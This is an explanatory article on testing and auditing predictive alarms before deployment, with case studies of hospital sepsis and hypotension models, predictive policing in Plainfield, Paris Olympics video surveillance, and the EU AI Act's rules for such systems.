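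False alarms can also be so frequent that operators hardly ever see a true one. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African airspace and classed 313 of them as false. Two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers would reliably respond to the next one.

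In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested a lighter alarm load in a simulated control room. Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a model of a formaldehyde plant under four levels of support. One group saw every alarm, while another had a system that filtered out the less critical ones. These alarms reported readings already outside their limits, but the operators still had to act before the fault led to a shutdown or an overheated reactor.

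Filtering made no significant difference to errors in the two scenarios with few alarms. In the third, a fault in the cooling system set off a flood of alarms, and an error meant letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. The group with the filter made fewer of these errors (p = 0.034). It also kept the temperature from spiking for longer, which is better, but the paper describes the group as slower to respond because it defines response time in this scenario as how long the operator prevented the spike.

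The result fits the idea that reducing alarms helps most when there are too many to handle, but it is not strong evidence. Comparing these two groups involved 31 statistical tests, so we would expect one or two to reach p < 0.05 by chance. Seven did, which suggests that filtering had some effect, though the result for errors could still be due to chance. The participants were also less experienced than most control-room operators.

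Filtering out unnecessary alarms is harder for forecasts than for a plant's readings. An engineer can identify ten temperature alarms caused by one broken pump and show only the most important. A ward camera that predicts falls can merge repeated warnings about the same patient, but if the remaining alarms concern different patients, reducing them requires a better forecast or a higher threshold, and a higher threshold would miss more falls.

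## Testing a forecast before it may trigger action

Once staff respond to an alarm, its record no longer shows what would have happened without the alarm. A hospital or factory therefore has to test a forecast before letting it trigger anything, and then expand its role in steps. The table gives an example of this kind of audit.

| Stage | Question | Data | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
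| Written statement | What will the alarm predict, and what will people do about it? | Costs and staffing | Staff and managers agree on the event, horizon, action and costs | No useful action fits into the lead time |
| Past data | Does the forecast beat simple rules? | Later dates and other sites | It beats every baseline at an affordable alarm rate | A simple rule does as well |
| Silent running | Does it work on live data? | Live data, with the output hidden | Recall and false alarms meet the agreed limits | Data arrive too late, or false alarms exceed the limit |
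| Advisory trial | Does a warning improve outcomes? | Cases with and without the warning | The benefit exceeds the cost of responding | Harm crosses a limit set beforehand |
| Limited automatic action | Can the machine act safely by itself? | One site and one reversible action | False actions stay within budget | They exceed it, and the alarm goes back to advising |

### Writing down what the alarm is for

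For a ward camera, the statement might be: "The alarm predicts a fall from bed within ten minutes. A nurse goes to the bedside. A fall counts as 50 times as bad as a visit." A team that does not fix the time window in advance can try several windows and report the one with the best results.

The event being forecast should not be something that staff decide. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys on ultrasound scans, where a case counted as blocked if the patient had surgery. Surgeons differ in when they operate, and a surgeon who saw the model's score might operate because of it.

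The team also needs a pass mark. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a committee of managers and clinicians set one for bed and chair alarms in Melbourne. Before the trial began, the members discussed how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbed sleep, and voted for 2 per 1,000 patient-days.

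### Testing on past data

If an engineer splits recordings at random, neighbouring seconds from the same patient's recording end up in both the training and the test data, and the model can score well by recognising the patient. The engineer should instead train on earlier months and test on later ones, with each patient in only one group, and keep at least one site out of training. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a commercial device with European clearance that did so much worse at an independent site that it needed retraining.

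The test set also needs safe cases that look dangerous, such as patients in the same rooms who sit up at night to reach for water. The paired safe videos described earlier serve this purpose for self-driving cars.

Leakage occurs when a test gives the model information that a live system would not yet have. For example, a nurse might raise the bed rails after a fall and record this under the time the shift began. The test would then let the model predict the fall from rails that were raised because of it. Leakage can also come from the choice of cases. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models on live hospital records, warns against excluding patients for reasons that become known only after the forecast. An engineer might leave out everyone who moved to intensive care that day, but a live system making a forecast at noon would have no record of a move at three. Testers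 can avoid leakage by rebuilding each forecast using only the records that had arrived by the time of that forecast.

The team should also use past data to choose the threshold. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* replayed 60,251 patient-days from a children's intensive care unit with different thresholds, intervals between forecasts and quiet periods after each alert. After this stage, the team should freeze the model and its settings.

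### Baselines a forecast must beat

The simplest baseline predicts that the current value won't change. If a pump's vibration is already near its limit, an alarm based on that prediction may do as well as one based on a neural network. The next section discusses this comparison for alarms that predict low blood pressure.

Another baseline uses only the place, the time and the person's history, and leaves out recent behaviour. Like the context-only control for surveillance video, it can reveal that a model only recognises risky situations.

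Random alarms at the same rate are a weak standard, as the robot monitors showed, but a necessary one when the horizon is long. If alarms sound at random a times a day and an alarm counts as correct up to w days before the event, the share of events they "catch" is about

1 − e^(−aw)

One random alarm a day would catch 63% of events with a one-day window.

A new forecast should also beat the rule that staff already use. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores for detecting deterioration in 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, did better than two of the three AI scores, but the third, eCART, did best of all six.

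Such comparisons have to hold one kind of error constant. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* tested a model live on 2,625 patients. The model's amber alert had a precision of 45% and a recall of 20%, while NEWS2, a later version of NEWS, had a precision of 16% and a recall of 38% at a threshold of 7. Those figures don't show which is better, because the model had higher precision and NEWS2 had higher recall. At a threshold of 9, NEWS2 had a recall of 18% and a precision of 23%, so the model was about twice as precise at nearly the same recall. There were 86 events in all, so recalls of 20% and 18% amount to about 17 and 15 events.

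### Silent running

*STEP* (2026) describes silent running as using a frozen model on live data at the site where it will be used, with its predictions hidden from staff. It cites a review that found 75 such tests of medical AI in 16 countries.

Silent running is the last chance to compare live forecasts with outcomes that the alarm has not changed, unless the team later withholds some warnings or responses.

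Forecasts often do worse when they run silently on live data. *DEPLOYR* silently tested 12 models that predict laboratory results, and their AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data. The paper suggests that patients had changed, that some data in the archive were not available in time on the live system, and that some live records did not match their archived equivalents. The base rate can change too. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 20.3% of the past test cases got worse within 96 hours, compared with 10.1% during silent running. For an alarm with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, that change alone would cut precision from 50% to 31%.

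*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes for 90 days, the P-WIN model used up to 550 items from each patient's record to estimate the risk of an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube. The 1,005 patients had 99 such emergencies. The researchers compared P-WIN with a 12-item version of the model, an existing rule-based tool, and the twice-daily staff meetings that identify high-risk patients.

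| | P-WIN | Existing tool | Staff meetings | 12-item version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events flagged 1–24 hours ahead (recall) | 73% | 39% | 23% | 69% |
| Precision of alerts | 4% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.12 | – | 0.21 |

P-WIN flagged 80% of events on past data. It flagged a smaller share in live use, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 64% to 81%, so the drop could be due to chance. With a higher threshold that matched the existing tool's alert rate, P-WIN still flagged 61% of events. A version that uses 12 items instead of 550 did about as well, which matters to a hospital that can't reliably supply all 550.

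The baselines above make the result less impressive. P-WIN flagged the first event for 36 of the 62 children who had one, or 58%. If it flagged 72 of the 99 events overall, it must have flagged 36 of the 37 later ones. A rule that repeated an alert every 12 hours for any child who had already had an emergency would have flagged all 37 without a model.

Children who had an event also averaged one alert per patient-day. At that rate, alerts at random times would have fallen within the 23-hour window before about 62% of events. This figure is rough because alert rates differed between children, but it suggests that P-WIN is better at identifying fragile children than at predicting when they will deteriorate. Tweedy and colleagues note that some children had alerts about every 12 hours for three days before their first event. Such a forecast may be more useful for deciding whom to discuss at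 a staff meeting than for calling a doctor to the bedside at once.

The comparison with the staff meetings is also biased in P-WIN's favour. Staff could act on their own concerns, and any emergency they prevented was not counted as a correct prediction by the meetings. Silent running shows outcomes without the new alarm, but existing care still affects those outcomes.

The trial also exposed technical problems. Requests for data sometimes failed, and the software then used the last stored values. A round of forecasts typically took eight minutes, which is acceptable for a warning hours ahead but too slow for a fall.

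### How long to run silently

Suppose the true false-alarm rate is λ an hour and false alarms occur independently. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 hours without a false alarm. That takes 3.4 years with one camera or 12.5 days with 100 cameras. But the 100-camera test measures only the average rate, which can hide a camera that raises far more false alarms than the rest because it faces a bright window, and it covers only one season.

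A single false alarm raises the required test time to about 47,000 hours. Even a system three times better than required, with one false alarm per 30,000 hours, would have a 63% chance of failing a test that allows no false alarms. The team should plan for a longer test and decide in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate.

A limit this strict suits a machine that stops a production line by itself. If a hospital ward can accept one false alarm a day, three days of testing without a false alarm are enough.

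Testing recall depends on the number of events instead. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the forecast must catch all 14 of 14 events. At the fall rate in the Korean hospital described earlier, observing 14 falls would take about 10,900 patient-days, or three and a half months with 100 patients.

### Testing whether the warning helps

Nobody receives a warning during silent running, so it can't show whether warnings help. The cleanest way to find out is to randomise by case. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the record system randomly assigned each patient with acute kidney injury to one of two groups. Doctors saw a pop-up about risky drugs for patients in one group, and the system only logged a silent alert for patients in the other. This alert responds to an injury already under way, but the method works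 equally well for forecasts. The silent group also shows what happens without warnings, so the team can keep measuring the forecast's accuracy.

Randomising by case works less well if staff learn from the warnings. A doctor who has seen ten pop-ups may start checking the same drugs for every patient, which makes the two groups more alike.

A staged rollout avoids some of this by switching on the alarm at one whole site after another, in random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues describe such a trial of DeepCARS, which uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Four Korean hospitals switched over during a year, and a seven-day gap at each switch doesn't count towards the period before or after it. Each hospital has its own threshold, chosen to produce about as many alerts as its existing system. To detect a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests, the researchers planned for about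 72,700 patients, about 7,000 of whom would trigger an alert. They expect results in 2027.

The large number of patients does not make up for having only four hospitals. Four hospitals can be put in just 24 different orders, so a new head nurse or a bad winter at one site could look like an effect of the alarm. The trial also had no criteria for stopping early, because its designers considered the risk minimal.

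The evidence is weaker still when a system is not introduced in random order. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards after three other hospitals introduced DeepCARS. Several of the researchers work for its maker. Most patients in the before group came from earlier years than those in the after group, so other improvements in care could explain the drop. When the researchers compared patients from the same hospital and year, the estimated reduction was 27%, but the interval ran from a 60% reduction to a 32% increase.

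Outcomes among patients who never trigger an alarm can reveal this problem. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in adult hospitals* describes a study that compared ten months of silent alerts with ten months of live ones. Deaths fell among patients who triggered alerts, but they also fell among patients who did not, whom the alerts could not have helped directly.

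Hospitals can also test an alarm they already have by removing it in stages. Pu and colleagues did this with bed and chair alarms on 18 wards, in random order. They checked every month whether falls had risen by more than the agreed margin of 2 per 1,000 patient-days, and would have stopped the trial if they had. Reducing the alarms just met the margin, as the data were compatible with an increase of up to 2.00, but eliminating them did not, as the increase could have been as high as 3.68. Wards told to reduce their alarms met the target in only 22 of 45 monthly checks, so the trial would understate any difference between the groups. The margin was also generous, as it exceeds the entire fall rate of the Korean hospital, though the Melbourne wards may have had more falls to begin with.

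### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A hospital that already uses an alarm everywhere can use regression discontinuity. Patients just above the threshold trigger a response and those just below it don't, but the two groups are otherwise much alike. Analysts fit a line to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), Gallo, Shieh and colleagues applied this at Stanford Hospital. A score of 65 on the Epic Deterioration Index prompted a nurse and a doctor to review the patient together. Among about 960 patients within seven points of that threshold, the alert reduced emergencies by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). An emergency meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care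 or a cardiac arrest.

Several checks supported the result. Scores did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and patients on both sides were similar in age and illness. There was no drop at 65 where the hospital had calculated scores silently, before the alert or on other wards. Data from silent running can therefore serve as a control years later.

However, the estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more. Calls and transfers are also staff decisions, and the joint review may have replaced some of them without making patients healthier. The result applies only to patients near 65.

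The Epic index is one of the two AI scores that NEWS outperformed. A mediocre forecast can apparently still be useful if it prompts a good response, but using NEWS to prompt the same joint review might have worked better.

Ordinary regression discontinuity assumes a fixed model and threshold. If engineers retrain the model on earlier patients' outcomes, one patient's treatment can change the next patient's score. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, offer a way around this:

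1. Calculate the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold.
2. Fit the outcomes to these sets of scores, separately for patients who got the response and those who didn't.
3. Predict both outcomes for patients near the current threshold and average the difference.

Updates can even help. A patient with a 12% risk gets the response while the threshold is 10%, and a similar patient doesn't after it rises to 15%, so analysts can compare the two directly. The method depends on these assumptions:

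- Patients with similar scores under every version would have similar outcomes if treated alike.
- The team can recalculate the old scores.
- Nobody adjusts the inputs to push a patient over the threshold.
- Treating one patient doesn't affect another's outcome. This fails if a nurse who answers one alarm leaves another patient alone.
- The mix of patients stays the same over time, which is awkward because a changing mix is a common reason to update a model.

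In simulations with 3,000 patients, the method estimated an effect of 24.0 percentage points when only the threshold changed, close to the true effect of 24.7. When the model itself changed, the estimate was 13.2 points, compared with a true effect of 9.0. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise waiting before the first update, moving only part of the way towards each new setting, and limiting how often updates happen, because the model may otherwise follow random noise.

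### Letting the machine act

Before an alarm acts automatically, the team can log what it would have done while a person still makes the decisions. The first automatic action should be one that staff can undo. It should be limited to one site, with someone present who can switch off the automatic response.

The team also needs a rule for when to return a robot to advising. Suppose the team allows an average of one false stop per 1,000 hours, and a robot makes four in its first 1,000 hours. A robot that met the limit would make four or more only about 2% of the time, so this one should return to advising while engineers look for the cause.

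### Controlling later changes

Besides forecasts and responses, the log should record the model version and any missing or late inputs, since nobody can recalculate old scores without them. Outcome data should come from more than one source. In the Basel trial of bed-exit alarms, Eichenbrenner and colleagues combined the hospital's fall database, care notes, the radar's own fall notifications and thermal video.

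The number of alarms, the share of missing inputs and the time staff take to respond can reveal a fault within days. A drop in recall or a fading benefit may take months to show. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a fall-prediction system that reduced falls at first but had no sustained effect on the trend and did not reduce injuries.

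A nurse should be able to silence one alarm, but only the group that agreed on the costs should change the threshold. If the supplier or a busy shift could raise it alone, the alarm in use would no longer be the one that passed the audit. How much of the audit to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Threshold moved within the tested range | A replay of logged scores, then a check of the alarm count |
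| Probabilities recalibrated | The test on past data, and the choice of threshold |
| Model retrained, or a camera or data feed replaced | Past data, then silent running beside the old version |
| New site | Silent running there, and a trial if staff respond differently |
| New event, horizon or action | The whole audit |

When a new version of a fall-prediction model runs silently beside the live one, the most informative cases are those where only the new version predicts a fall, because no alarm has prompted a nurse to prevent it.

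### When to take a shorter path

People may come to harm while an audit runs. P-WIN flagged 8 of the 10 cases in which children needed resuscitation, but no clinician saw the alerts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of a warning based on heart tracings. Among high-risk patients, 2.4% of those without the warning died of heart causes, compared with 0.2% of those with it.

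But the team can't know beforehand which kind of alarm it has. At 0.21 alerts per patient per day and about 96 patients, P-WIN would have produced roughly 1,800 alerts in 90 days. If staff could have prevented a tenth of the 72 events it flagged, about seven emergencies happened because the alerts were kept silent. The silence also spared staff from answering more than 1,700 false alarms, which would have taken time from other sick children.

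Too little testing is a more common problem than too much, at least in medicine. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers found that only 3 of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, though many of those devices don't make forecasts. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the leader of a project on silent trials says she would like these trials to become mandatory.

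Shorter testing is reasonable when the event is serious, the response is harmless and requires few resources, and staff can switch the alarm off at once. A team could then run the model silently only long enough to find data faults, then randomise by case. Half of the alarms would help people from the first day, while the other half would continue the silent test. Such a trial need not be expensive. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a London hospital trial that used the record system and routine care to handle consent, randomisation and outcomes, without a dedicated research team.

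Showing the score without an alarm is even safer, but it may not help. Kim, Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which passively displaying patients' risk did not improve their outcomes. Urgency is a poor reason to skip a stage of testing for forecasts that trigger police stops, because a false alarm harms someone who was never in danger.

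## What audits of deployed forecasts found and what the law requires

Hospitals and police forces often start acting on a forecast before anyone except its maker has tested it. Researchers, journalists and an official French committee examined four alarm systems already in use. In each case, one of the audit stages in the previous section would have revealed the main weakness before anyone relied on the alarm.

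### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The alarm sounded in 18% of stays, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the local tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

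The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors usually place when they already suspect an infection. Tuning the threshold would not have fixed this flaw. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment* that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports higher values, up to 0.83, from other outside tests. A hospital could have found the flaw when testing the model on past data, by replaying old records and stopping each one at the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

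Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. In the table, each site's threshold is the score that gives a recall of 60%.

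| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per hospital visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarms per sepsis case caught within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those cases count as misses (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

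The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't copy another's. Michigan would miss far more cases with MetroHealth's threshold than with its own. The excluded cases were patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The model can't score such patients reliably, although many may have been so ill that doctors needed no forecast.

The test may also make the new version look better than it is. Sepsis was defined partly by whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a live alarm can prompt those orders. The new version's alarms were live, while the old version ran without alerting staff. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were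 still using the old one.

These figures don't measure whether patients benefit, but there is some evidence that a different alarm, COMPOSER, helps them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after the alarm went live, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.5. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain some of the drop.

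A randomised trial at MetroHealth, using Epic's first model, gives stronger evidence. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care, either alone or with an alarm that flagged the record and messaged a pharmacist. Patients with the alarm got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 without it, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial was small and took place at one site, but it fits the Stanford result described earlier, where a mediocre forecast also prompted a useful response.

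### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with kidney failure, heart damage and death. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, uses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery to predict whether a patient's mean pressure will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that in the original test, the index had 88% recall and a 13% false-alarm rate 15 minutes ahead. But the developers compared episodes below 65 mmHg with periods above 75 mmHg and left out the range in between.

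This selection can make a simple rule appear to predict drops in blood pressure. Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 70 mmHg, and 20 of them drop below 65 within ten minutes while the other 80 stay at 70. The selection keeps the 20 as examples of coming danger and discards the 80 because their pressure is never above 75. An alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is 70 would be right every time in the selected data, but only one time in five in an operating theatre.

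*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* argues that the model therefore learned mainly to read the current pressure. In a study of 100 patients, the index and the pressure at the same moment had a correlation of magnitude 0.99. The title of a 2024 study by Mulder and colleagues states its result: *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension during Noncardiac Surgery Compared to a Mean Arterial Pressure Threshold*. An anaesthetist could therefore get much the same warning by setting an ordinary pressure alarm a little above 65.

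Two alarms with the same AUC may give different amounts of warning, so AUC alone isn't enough to compare them. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) uses more practical measures: the time from alarm to event, precision and the share of events missed.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), a team that included Edwards employees, answered the criticism in *Comparison of Differences in Cohort (Forwards) and Case Control (Backwards) Methodological Approaches* with a new analysis of 2,022 patients that did not select cases by their outcome. They reported that the AUC for predictions five minutes ahead was still about 0.92. This shows that the index can predict low pressure, which the critics hardly dispute, but a buyer needs to know whether it predicts better than the pressure reading already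 on the monitor.

Trials of the index have had mixed results. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a randomised trial with 99 patients, the median of the average depth of low blood pressure during the operation was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. The index group also had more high blood pressure and received more of a drug that raises blood pressure. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports a trial with 214 patients that found no benefit, possibly because anaesthetists ignored the alerts or had too little time to act on them. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled nine studies with 364 patients in each group and found less low blood pressure with the index, by a little over half a standard deviation.

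These trials compared the index plus a treatment plan with usual care. They can't show how much of the benefit came from the forecast, because an ordinary alarm at 72 mmHg with the same plan might have worked as well. Adding a third group with such an alarm would test this. Trials of this size also provide little evidence on whether fewer patients suffer organ damage. The developers could have caught the original problem using past data by keeping the cases between 65 and 75 mmHg and comparing the index with the current pressure.

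### Geolitica's crime forecasts in Plainfield

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, used police reports to forecast where and when crimes were likely each day. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

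Geolitica maintained that patrols sent to the predicted places make crime there less likely, so if no crime followed a forecast, a patrol might have prevented it. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excluded every location that officers had visited. Only Plainfield supplied patrol records covering a long enough period to allow this. The exclusion deals with deterrence but may introduce a different bias. If officers went to the most dangerous places first, the remaining forecasts would be less accurate than the full set.

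A success rate below 0.5% can still be better than chance, because crime in any one small area on a given day is rare. If a randomly chosen area had a matching crime 0.05% of the time, forecasts that were right 0.4% of the time would be eight times as accurate as random guesses. The published rates aren't enough to determine whether the software beat chance, or whether it beat a map of last year's crimes, which costs almost nothing to make.

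These rates limit how much a visit can cost and still be worthwhile. Suppose a patrol prevents half of the crimes at the places it visits. By the cost formula given earlier, at a success rate of 0.4%, a visit is worthwhile only if the harm from a crime is at least 500 times the cost of the visit. For burglaries, with a success rate of 0.1%, the harm must be at least 2,000 times the cost. A brief detour by a passing car might meet that standard for a robbery, but a long patrol probably would not.

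A captain told The Markup that officers rarely, if ever, used the forecasts and that the department dropped the software for that reason. A written statement of what officers would do with each forecast might have revealed this problem before the city paid for the software. The department could also have generated forecasts for a few months without acting on them and compared their accuracy with that of a map of past crimes. This would have tested the software without patrols deterring the crimes it predicted. It would not have removed the self-confirming loop in policing data, because the police records would still reflect earlier patrols.

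Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and bought some of its technology, according to Wired's *The Maker of ShotSpotter Is Buying the World's Most Infamous Predictive Policing Tech* (2023). SoundThinking sells its own patrol-planning software, ResourceRouter. In Britain, Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 police forces had used forecasts of where crime would happen and 11 had used forecasts about individuals.

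### Video alarms at the Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to run AI software on security-camera images at large events. It looks for things such as a person on railway tracks, an abandoned bag or a dense crowd. The software detects these things rather than forecasting them, but its alarms also go through a threshold, a human check and a response. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), is unusual because it records how many correct alarms were useful. The table shows the results for RATP, the Paris transport operator, during the Olympics.

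| Alarm | Correct | False | Precision | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |

Only 14 of 2,085 alarms (about 1 in 150) were useful, although three-quarters were technically correct. For example, the software can correctly detect a person in a forbidden area who turns out to be a maintenance worker. At SNCF, France's national railway, 81 of 102 correct alarms for abandoned objects during the Olympics concerned cleaning equipment. There were also exceptional numbers of police and staff at the Games, so someone on the spot had often already seen the problem.

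SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alarms were correct. But the true share can't have been above 78%, given SNCF's own count of correct intrusion alarms across all six events. Its alarms led to four interventions across the Olympics and Paralympics.

Cannes had the heaviest alarm load. It tested different software at its film festival, and the system raised 37,194 alarms, or about one every 28 seconds if it ran throughout the 12-day festival. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The city later reduced the load by raising the thresholds and moving the cameras. At the city's Christmas market, officers went to check a weapon alarm and found a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

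The report contains very little information about misses. To count them, someone has to watch the same video without the software, and operators rarely did this. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of the video, and would have liked staff to leave bags or walk into forbidden areas to see whether the alarm sounded. Some operators also set thresholds so high that certain alarms almost never sounded. RATP's alarm for sudden crowd movements gave no warnings at the Olympics, and nobody knows whether there were any such movements to detect.

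The Paris police dropped the detection of fallen people after early tests because it worked so badly. In Cannes, the software misidentified the pavement as a person on the ground. Wintics, whose software the Paris police used, accepts that this function has limits but says they were known when the state awarded the contract.

Silent running with staged events would have exposed both the misses and the useless alarms before the Games. By the earlier calculation, 14 test bags would have been enough to confirm a recall of at least 80%, if the software had found them all. SNCF did apply one part of an audit well by not using the software in stations where nobody could reach the scene in time.

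The evidence had little influence on how long the experiment lasted. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. In *Amendement n° 211 (Rect)*, Pauget, a member of the lower house, proposed moving the experiment's end date from March 2025 to the end of 2027. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group, recounts that the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the bill it was attached to. Parliament then used a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics to extend the experiment to 2027.

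In July 2026 France passed a wider security law, known as RIPOST, which extends the experiment to 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the software may now also watch the surroundings of public buildings and places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net campaigns against the technology, but these terms give grounds for its concern that use will become permanent. The group also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue.

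### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

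The Act uses the definition of profiling from data-protection law, which covers automated analysis of a person's behaviour and movements. The ban might therefore apply to software that uses only a man's movements to forecast that he will rob a shop. The exemption could apply if officers already had evidence that he was planning a robbery.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The table uses the categories in the Act as adopted in 2024.

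| Use | Position under the Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's offending from profiling alone | Ban, Article 5 | February 2025 |
| Police assessment of a person's risk of offending that also uses other evidence | High-risk, Annex III | December 2027 |
| Forecasting where crime will happen, without profiling individuals | Not on the list | – |
| Video that identifies people remotely by their faces, where the law allows it | High-risk, Annex III | December 2027 |
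| Video alarms for bags or crowds that don't use biometric data | Usually not on the list | – |
| Safety components for road traffic or for water, gas, heating or electricity supply | High-risk, Annex III | December 2027 |
| Medical software that needs an outside safety assessment | High-risk, Article 6(1) | August 2028 |
| Automatic emergency braking in cars | Separate vehicle rules, so most duties don't apply directly | – |

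The high-risk duties would thus not apply to most of the French alarms or Geolitica's forecasts, but they would usually apply to a sepsis alarm. A maintenance forecast counts as a safety component only if it protects people or property. For example, a monitor that warns of dangerous water pressure could qualify, but a program that only saves a utility money on spare parts would not.

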